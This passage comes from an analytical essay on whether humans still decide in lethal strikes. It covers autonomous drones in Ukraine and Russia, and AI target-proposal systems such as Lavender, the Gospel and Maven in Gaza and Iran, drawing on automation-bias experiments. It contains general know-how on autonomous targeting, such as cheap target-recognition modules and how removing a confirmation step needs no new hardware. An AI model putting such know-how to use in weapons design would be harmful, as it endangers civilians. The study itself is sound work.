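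Unlike a weapon that attacks as soon as it detects a match, an analyst who has days to study a pattern can still decide that it means nothing. But signature strikes are a problem for the argument that human control protects dignity, because a person approved each strike and people were still killed for fitting a description.

### Fifty-four countries

Drone Wars UK, a campaigning research group, counts the countries that have larger, reusable armed drones such as the Reaper and Turkey's Bayraktar TB2. Its list excludes drones that destroy themselves in an attack.

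| Date | Countries |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | 26 |
| March 2025 | 48 |
| November 2026 | 54 |

All three figures come from Drone Wars UK. The first is from *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), the second is from *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), and the third is the number of entries in *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). Some entries are doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its drones, and Turkish forces may operate the ones in Somalia. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a total of 118 countries, which presumably includes much smaller weapons.

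Governments can own armed drones without adopting the American practice of using them to kill chosen individuals. By 2022, eleven countries had used armed drones across a border and nine had used them within their own borders. China makes and exports them but has no known record of using them in a conflict, and the Maldives uses its drones for patrols at sea. Other governments appear to single out individuals. In February 2026, a drone operated by the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed the spokesperson of the rebel group M23, and in June a Moroccan drone killed a commander of the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara.

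Much of the growth in armed drone use has been in Africa, where Canadian Naval Review's *International Drone SITREP* counts 484 strikes in thirteen countries in 2024. Drone Wars UK accuses several African governments of "aping the counterterror strategy of western states", with heavy civilian casualties. In April 2026 a Nigerian strike on what the air force called a terrorist enclave killed at least 100 civilians, according to local and human rights organisations.

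Western strikes may have shown these governments what drones could do, but the supply of drones explains at least as much. Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since 2021, and a TB2 costs about $5 million. Many of the buyers were already fighting insurgents at home and needed no American precedent to justify bombing them. The precedent is a more plausible cause when a government kills a chosen person in another country and calls it self-defence. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that there is no treaty specifically on armed drones to prevent this.

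### What the public thought

Most Americans approved of drone strikes, but there is little sign that years of use increased their approval. Pew Research Center found 56 per cent in favour in February 2013 and 58 per cent in May 2015, while disapproval rose from 26 to 35 per cent. Another 2013 poll found 75 per cent in favour, probably partly because its wording presented the targets as a threat to the country. These polls have no counterpart from before 2001, so they cannot show whether the first strikes changed opinion.

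Elsewhere, people mostly disapproved of American drone strikes. In 39 of the 44 countries Pew surveyed in 2014, more people opposed the strikes than supported them. Familiarity with the strikes had not produced general acceptance, though people's answers may also have reflected their views of the United States.

Americans seem to care whether drone strikes are legal as well as whether they work. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that criticizing the strikes as unlawful reduced support for them more than criticizing them as ineffective. This fits poorly with the view that people accept whatever works, and it suggests that governments benefited from defending the strikes in legal terms.

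The practice of targeted killing changed more than the written rules or public opinion did. The ban on assassination stayed in force under a narrower reading, and presidents added and removed limits of their own. There is no good evidence that public approval rose.

### Whether drones prepared the way for autonomy

The best evidence that drones contributed directly to delegating part of the work of identifying targets, rather than only preceding it, is the data they produced. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software search drone video for objects of interest, because analysts could not keep up with it. Years of drone operations had supplied the recorded video the software needed to learn from and the people who knew what to look for.

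The way officials defended drones may also have helped. Banka and Quinn note that the technology gave some factual support to claims that strikes were highly precise and killed few civilians. In 2018 American diplomats argued similarly at the CCW that autonomous weapons' greater precision could make the laws of war easier to follow. It is hard to object to a machine that proves more precise than a human crew if precision justifies the strike.

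The link between the aircraft themselves is weaker. Ukraine used its TB2s heavily in the first months of the Russian invasion, but observers have seldom seen them since August 2022. Ukrainian pilots also argued that Russian air defences would shoot down Reapers. The autonomous drones now used in Ukraine are mostly small and cheap. Jamming gave Ukraine a reason to develop them that was unrelated to targeted killing.

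Drones arguably also strengthened the norm against delegation. Their defenders could say that a person made every decision to kill, which gave them a reason to promise that this would continue. Bode and Huelss (2017) quote the British government's assurance that its weapons "will always be under human control", and its statement that it did not intend to develop armed autonomous aircraft. But Britain's idea of control included a person being "involved in setting appropriate parameters", which could describe someone who programs a weapon and never sees the target. Britain also defined autonomy so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified. Its promise therefore strengthened the wording of the norm more than its content.

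Public opinion offers somewhat better support. After two decades of American drone strikes, nearly all the Americans in a 2022 experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka still wanted a person to pick the target, but that preference weakened when they read that the machine made fewer mistakes.

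## Whether the war in Ukraine removed the human decision

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine watches its camera feed and steers it by radio into a vehicle or trench. A jammer near the target can drown out the signal, usually in the last few seconds, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Software on the drone can finish the attack without a signal, which is the main reason both armies have been automating more of the attack.

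This argument differs from the one for automating air defence, where crews had too little time to decide. A drone pilot may have enough time but be unable to communicate with the weapon.

### Where the person stops choosing

When a pilot flies the drone all the way to the target, jamming usually makes it miss. The common remedy is software that guides the drone over the last stretch. The pilot picks out a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the drone aimed at that truck even if it moves and the signal drops. A person has still chosen the truck, but once the signal drops, the pilot can't call off the attack if a child walks up to it.

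At the next step, the person no longer chooses the individual target. Somebody sets an area and a type of object, and the drone searches the area and attacks whatever its software recognises as a match.

| Arrangement | What a person chooses | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies throughout | This truck, with the option to abort until impact | The drone usually misses |
| Software holds a chosen target | This truck, with no option to abort once the link is gone | The drone still attacks this truck |
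| Software searches an area | The area and the type of target | Nothing changes, because the drone needs no link |

Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, describes how cheap the hardware for these steps has become. Missiles could navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures as early as the 1980s. The unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, and a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. Recognising targets takes a more powerful module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which anyone can buy. A drone with that module can propose a target and wait for an operator to confirm it, and Molfar points out that removing the confirmation step requires no new equipment.

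But an army can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no radio jammer can affect. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has also fitted the long-range drones it sends against Kyiv with mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another. Jamming therefore explains why armies want autonomy, but it doesn't show that they have no alternative.

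Molfar also says that without satellite links or relays, Russia can hit only fixed sites far behind the front, whereas a drone that finds its own targets could hunt moving vehicles there. It thinks that large numbers of drones would make up for software that is wrong a quarter of the time. That may be true for the attacker, who loses a cheap drone with each mistake, but in a town, mistaken strikes can hit civilians.

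### How widely each is used

NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, in an interview published on 31 July, said Ukrainian drones account for about 95 per cent of Russian losses along the front. Fedorov was defence minister until that month and is a keen promoter of drones, so the figure may be too high. Travis Metz, an American defence official, said in the same week that Ukraine would make between 6 and 7 million small piloted attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month.

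Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of these drones carry guidance software. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that until August 2026 armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Drones that select their own targets were still experimental on both sides. Interceptors, which ram other drones, are a separate group and, like most air defence weapons, mainly destroy machines. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* attributes nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills to them and reports success rates of up to 95 per cent when AI assists.

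### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist (10 June 2026), in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode" around mid-2024. In this mode, the drones had no link to anyone and attacked whatever they found in a set area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones later flew over and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

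If this is accurate, it is the clearest known case of delegation in the war, because nobody had seen the soldiers before the drones attacked them and nobody could have stopped the drones if the soldiers had tried to surrender.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, wrote in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence. He has an interest in the matter, since he sells drones and wants looser rules. The attacking drones sent back no video. The piloted ones presumably did, but their footage has not become public. The later flights could show that the soldiers were dead, but in a heavily contested area that does not establish what killed them.

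The claim has come to sound firmer as it has been repeated. Two days after the disclosure, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and it changed "a couple" of soldiers to two. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) referred to "at least two combatants". No new evidence had appeared in between. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the analyst Gerald Mako argues that even a disputed claim can change doctrine and purchasing before anyone settles the facts, because armed forces prepare for what an enemy might already have. By this reasoning, a reported precedent could have effects even if it were false.

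The UN panel that reported on the Kargu-2 drone's use in Libya in 2020 wrote that the drone's users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not say that an attack in this mode had killed anyone, or how it knew which mode the drone was in. Many later accounts nevertheless treat Libya as the first time an autonomous weapon killed a person.

### Three deaths at a petrol station

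On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to Ukrainian investigators, an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was supposed to find the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

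The evidence here is much better than for the 2024 test. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found drones with cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator's signal. They showed reporters the wreckage of two, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own.

This evidence does not quite prove that the drone chose its target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent, and it might carry a camera only to navigate. The claim depends on the code. Investigators say they could read it because it was unencrypted, and that it listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The investigators belong to one side in the war, and the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, several kinds of evidence support the claim, and Ukraine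 had found similar wreckage before July.

| | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | A UN panel | The drones' supplier | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| What a person chose | Unclear | An area | A petrol station |
| What the software was to choose | Unclear | Anything it found | Propane tanks |
| Deaths attributed to the autonomous mode | None specified | "A couple" of soldiers | Three civilians |
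| Published physical evidence of autonomy | None | None | Computers from similar drones |
| Strength of the evidence | Weak | Weak to moderate | Fairly strong |

The better-documented case therefore involves less delegation. A person picked the petrol station and left only the exact point of impact to the machine. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, which is also true of much artillery fire. The missing link mattered because a pilot watching the video might have steered round the building or seen the people sheltering nearby and turned away. (A pilot willing to attack a petrol station in a city might also have carried on.)

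### What a drone does when it loses contact

Russia continued after July, attacking Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours and thinks Russia was using the attack to calibrate the guidance.

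NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said jamming over Kyiv was forcing Russian drones to select targets with their own systems. The jamming could not bring the drones down or divert them. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a Financial Times report in which Beskrestnov describes two settings, one that makes a jammed drone keep looking for a target until it runs out of fuel and another that makes it strike wherever it is.

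On this account, defenders can remove the attacker's control in mid-flight by jamming the link. The weapon might count as human-in-the-loop at launch and out of the loop twenty minutes later. Russia chose in advance what its drones do when they lose the link. It could also have programmed them to climb and look for a signal, or to come down in a river.

It is unclear which of the December deaths resulted from this. A drone hit the roof of a shopping centre on 3 December and killed at least four people, but the summary does not record whether that drone had lost contact or picked the building by itself. The uncertainty is useful to Russia. When strikes damaged embassies, France accused Russia of deliberately choosing the districts where they stand, while the Ukrainian explanation of jammed drones implies that some of the damage was haphazard. Both could be true of different drones, and an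 outsider can't tell from the damage which explanation applies to a particular strike.

### What Ukraine permits

Reports in June said that Ukraine's defence ministry had banned fully autonomous lethal strikes. In an article last updated on 20 August, UNITED24 Media described the ban as still in force but also wrote that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" for deploying autonomous weapons. This suggests that the ban is an internal ministry rule rather than a law. A minister could probably change such a rule without much public debate.

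Reports also differ on what the rule forbids. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. UNITED24 Media writes that a human must verify the target in the final stages of interception. Mako describes the broadest ban, on any use of AI in the final stage. Taken literally, that would outlaw the lock-on software that Meduza says both sides use at scale. The sensible reading is that a person must choose or confirm the target and software may then follow it, but none of the three outlets quotes the rule.

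Even with the ban in place, Ukraine's forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, Fedorov said in the July interview. Meduza, which reported his remarks, had seen no reports of deaths from these attacks. The rule may exempt trials or cover only attacks on people, or someone may confirm each target after the software selects it. If the systems do attack without confirmation, the ministry has been allowing in trials what it forbids in general, as one would expect if the rule were about to change.

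The prohibition may also have changed since August. President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July, which could have removed the strongest advocate of autonomy from the ministry. But Fedorov kept campaigning, and in September he launched an "Army of Robots" initiative meant to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

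### How people reacted to the disclosure

Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports that officials at a news conference insisted that humans have the final call. By Finnemore and Sikkink's criterion, governments respond this way when a norm still has force. Kokhanovskyy's behaviour suggests the opposite. The maker of the Kargu-2 had denied autonomous use, but Kokhanovskyy disclosed such use voluntarily at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. Other officials there said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

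Academic critics disagreed about what the test meant. One called the news horrendous and a theft of human dignity, according to Tom's Hardware. Another inferred that the test had shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. Hoskins also expected any country facing an existential threat to use whatever it has. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, asked for clearer rules.

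Most of the people quoted in this debate are engineers, officials and academics. The soldiers who would launch these drones, or face them, have had little say in it. They might disagree with each other as well as with the critics, because a drone that needs no pilot spares soldiers a dangerous job but could also attack infantry on their own side.

Allied governments have kept to general positions. In November, Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) gave the American standard as "appropriate levels of human judgement" and the French one as a human in the decision-making loop. Neither responds to the test. But the disclosure does not seem to have slowed the trade in Ukrainian drones. By 2 July Ukraine had signed six agreements under its new export scheme, and a week later Zelensky said that documents were in place for the United States to receive several types of drone for testing. These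 deals cover drones in general, so they aren't an endorsement of "Terminator mode". Still, Ukraine faced no obvious penalty for it, and the history of submarine warfare suggests that a norm weakens when breaking it has no consequences.

### A norm holding, or a first step

People who think the norm of human control has survived can cite Ukraine's ban, which stood at least until August. They can also argue that the 2024 test was never repeated, but Niles reports only that Kokhanovskyy's own company has not repeated it. Since then, Ukraine's armed forces have begun trials in Crimea, and Russia has moved from trials over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026 to attacks on Kyiv in December.

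An army may also drop a method because it worked badly. Ten drones hit two men and a truck, a modest result for drones that attack everything they see. If poor results ended the experiment, the restraint will last only until the software improves, which is what the view that acceptance follows results would predict.

On present evidence, the test looks more like an early step than an isolated breach, at least in military practice. But being early doesn't show that it caused what followed. Russia began developing these technologies in 2023, before the test, and was trying out autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia a month before New Scientist published. Russian troops could have worked out what had happened from wreckage, but nothing public suggests that they did. Jamming and cheap computers are enough to explain Russia's conduct. The test may have mattered more inside Ukraine, because some of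 the people now discussing the rules may have known about it all along.

Knowing why the company stopped and where armies use these drones would provide better evidence. An order from the ministry or a lawyer's objection would show that the norm influenced the company's decision, while a report of a poor hit rate would not. If armies use search-and-attack drones because of jamming, the drones should appear where links fail and stay rare where pilots can keep a connection. Their spread to quiet sectors with good reception would suggest that letting the machine choose had become a habit.

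If the ministry loosens its rule by exempting only radars and empty vehicles, the rule would still prohibit autonomous attacks on people, as the Red Cross wants. Exempting any target inside a marked area would make the approach tested in 2024 official policy.

The clearest evidence would come from the response to a mistake, as it did when the US Army restricted Patriot in 2003. If one of the drones in Crimea killed a family, and Ukraine suspended the trials and explained why, the norm would have held despite a strong temptation to drop it. If Ukraine instead blamed the jamming and continued the trials, the ban would have become a formality.

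## Whether people still decide when AI proposes the targets: Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, the drones that search an area can attack without anyone approving the target. In Gaza and Iran, decision-support software sorted through intelligence and proposed people and buildings to attack, but Israeli and American officers still approved the targets. This delegates less to the software, but how much less depends on what the officers checked. For Gaza, most of the public evidence about those checks comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. For Iran, it comes mainly from press reports about an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by late October 2026.

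### From data to a list

Software can propose people as targets by comparing them with people whom analysts already consider fighters. The analysts give it data, such as phone contacts and movements, on those they consider fighters. The software finds features that these people share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Someone sets a threshold, everyone who scores above it goes on a list, and an officer approves or rejects each name.

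The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a machine of this kind in a 2021 book published under a pen name. Features that could raise a person's score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are weak signs of militancy in a war zone, where civilians also lose phones and flee their homes.

People make at least two important choices before any name reaches the approving officer. They choose the examples the software learns from and the threshold for how closely a person must match them to be listed. If the examples include civil servants, the software will look for people who behave like civil servants. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list by adding weaker matches.

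### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with its sister site Local Call, describes a system called the Gospel that recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. The report draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services.

The Israeli military's spokesperson had already said on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the army's target machine generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with the 50 a year the army had once produced in Gaza.

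Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force ran out of targets after three weeks in the 2014 war and after ten days in the 2021 war. In 2023 the military attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. The Gospel probably helped to remove this limit, but the army also became willing to attack more kinds of building, so software can't explain the whole increase.

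Each target file included the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. One official who had worked on earlier operations said that commanders would not always have approved a strike on a house with that marking, and would have done so only if a senior Hamas commander lived there. A general order like this settles the moral question for thousands of files at once, so the officer handling each file only has to check a number against a limit.

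### Lavender

+972 and Local Call reported on a second system, Lavender, in April 2024. Their report, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces, relies on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

In earlier wars, the Israeli army had bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had checked the evidence against each one. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes. It could not vet so many people by hand. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender and judged that 90 per cent had links to Hamas.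 According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

At its peak the system produced 37,000 names. A senior officer the report calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked person came home. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though B. said the limit dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. B. said officers lowered the threshold when there were too few targets, and at times the system began listing police officers and civil defence workers.

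The Israeli military rejects much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom it could attack. It said its directives required analysts to verify every target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one. It denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

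Some of the disagreement may arise because the military describes its directives while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the IDF wrote that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This statement is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In footage that +972 obtained, the colonel describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and mentions that the army used it in 2021.

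| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel speeds up target production | The military | Confirms it |
| The target machine generated 100 targets a day in 2021 | Kochavi, on the record | The claim comes from its own former chief |
| Software found people by their likeness to militants | A colonel, in a recorded lecture | Denies using AI to identify terrorists |
| Lavender listed 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies having such a kill list |
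| About 10 per cent were errors | Unnamed officers | Gives no figure in its reply |
| Review took 20 seconds | One unnamed officer | Says analysts verify each target |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable | Two unnamed officers | Says it assesses each strike separately |

The officers' accounts also don't fully agree with each other. They said the army decided to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, the army used the lists for this bombing only very briefly. Others described a longer period. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't establish how accurate the reporting is unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and found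 that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### What the reported figures imply

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent, or about 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names.

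Lowering the threshold would have raised the error rate. Suppose 20,000 people had high scores and 10 per cent of them were errors. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom 30 per cent were errors, the list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent. To measure the new error rate, the army would have had to take a new sample each time it moved the threshold, and the officers mention only one sample.

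The officers who checked the sample also used their own idea of what counted as a link to Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. More of the names would have counted as errors under a stricter definition.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for a hundred officers. Kochavi said the army's targets division had hundreds of staff, so a serious review seems to have been possible, though it would have slowed the bombing considerably.

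According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer who checks only that the target is male will approve all of these errors, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". If that is accurate, B. could formally refuse a target but lacked the information to do so, which is what Bode calls nominal human control.

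### How readily people defer to a machine

Officers with more time and information might still have accepted the software's proposals because of automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

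Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. That figure understates how often they deferred, because they had no reason to switch when the adviser agreed with them. Because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, the adviser should have disagreed in about half the rounds. If nearly all the switching happened in those rounds, participants deferred in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

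People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch to follow it, with an estimated probability of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain, because few participants were near the top of the scale and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. But if the pattern is real, a short training course could make an officer more likely to defer to AI.

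People also deferred to human advisers. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, people switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm. An officer might therefore be just as uncritical of a trusted colleague, although a colleague can't produce a hundred targets a day.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested decisions with higher imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had said it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

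When the robot's identification differed from theirs, people reversed their own 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67 per cent of the time in the second, which had 423. In the second experiment, their accuracy was 65 per cent before the advice and 41 per cent after contrary advice, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Whether the adviser looked human made little difference. People still reversed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements when the advice came from a machine through a text box.

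Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble military procedure, and trained officers might behave differently. But the experiments could also understate the problem, because people in both studies gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer working through Lavender's list would see the machine's answer first and have no earlier judgement to defend. The independent examination that the IDF says it requires would be a good remedy if officers carried it out.

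People may resist a machine more when it gives moral advice than when it reports facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. People's accounts of their own reasoning may not match what they do. Still, target software may meet less resistance because it usually presents its output as a fact about who someone is, even though people made moral choices when they set the threshold and the number of acceptable deaths.

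### The strikes in Iraq and Iran

The United States was using similar tools before the reports about Lavender appeared. Project Maven, which began as software for searching drone video, helped with American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whose case The Independent later reported. He is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted airstrike. "AI-assisted" can cover anything from finding a site to scheduling an aircraft, so the label does not establish that the software caused his death.

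Iran was a much larger case. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed in March 2026 that it was using advanced AI tools and emphasised that humans made the final targeting decisions. Bloomberg reported that the United States used the Maven Smart System to attack 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,000 in ten days. The system, built by the software company Palantir, used Anthropic's model Claude until a dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to bring in other suppliers. By a White House count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

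This pace doesn't prove that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly, though critics often cite it as proof. If a hundred people were reviewing targets at every hour of the first day, each target could have had 2.4 hours of someone's attention. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war, but the use of some buildings could have changed since then.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 123 children died. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, and a UN mission put the total at 157. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The headline overstates the findings, which list outdated satellite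 imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, says investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Their results were still unpublished on 23 October. It is well established that the strike killed more than 150 people and that American forces were using AI to help find targets, but accounts of AI's role in choosing this target rely on unnamed officials.

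If the reports are right, the software may have passed on a mistake that was already in its data. A person who checked the recommendation against the same old imagery would have found no mismatch. Human approval protects against this kind of error only if the reviewer looks at something the software did not use, such as a recent photograph. That takes people, and the reports suggest that the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

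People did catch another error that spring. CNN reported that US Special Operations Command had produced an intelligence report, written partly with AI, that wrongly claimed a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to intercept the ship when further investigation revealed the error.

### Whether the tools could reduce harm

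Defenders argue that these systems give officers more information, which helps them spare civilians. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the Gospel identified enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics told the broadcaster that the system was unproven at best.

Some of the argument is plausible. Software can compare new images with old ones across thousands of sites, which might have revealed the school in Minab. An Israeli military source told the Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building before a strike and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. B. considered Lavender's statistical method more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An experiment by Horowitz and Kahn also offers some support. Among its less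 confident participants, those with more background in AI made better use of an algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from around 50 per cent to nearly 70.

But better information reduces harm only if commanders use it for that purpose. The New York Times reported that Israel used AI to analyse phone calls and help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians. The software had apparently helped find the right man, and the civilian deaths resulted from the decision to bomb him there.

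If software halved the civilian deaths in an average strike but allowed an army to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would still rise by half. To find out whether the Gospel reduced harm, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without it, under the same limit on civilian deaths. Israel changed its tools and its limits in the same few weeks, so researchers can't separate their effects using the overall death toll. RUSI judges that AI could improve targeting, but that Israel seems to have used it more for speed than for accuracy.

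### What became acceptable

Other armed forces were using target-proposing software before the war in Gaza. The United States used Maven in 2022 to share targeting information with Ukraine, which now uses AI in planning its own long-range strikes. The systems could look alike because armed forces share suppliers and want to act quickly. Even governments that had learned from Gaza would have little reason to cite it as a model, so a lack of citations would be only weak evidence that it had no influence.

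The United States, Israel's main ally, did not publicly condemn the software when the Lavender report appeared, though Dawn reported that it was looking into it. The clearest objection came from UN special rapporteurs, who condemned the use of both systems, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). Some of +972's sources said the army stopped generating junior targets for bombing at home partly because of American pressure and partly because most of the homes had been destroyed. If so, the American objection had some effect, but it was probably more about the number of deaths than the use of AI, since less than two years later the United States was using AI to help select thousands of targets in Iran.

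Israel and the United States have both defended themselves by pointing to the people involved, the IDF to its analysts and Central Command to its human decision-makers. After Minab, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. None of them argued that software should be allowed to decide. The norm that a person must approve each strike therefore still has force, at least in what officials say, though they have not specified how much that person must know.

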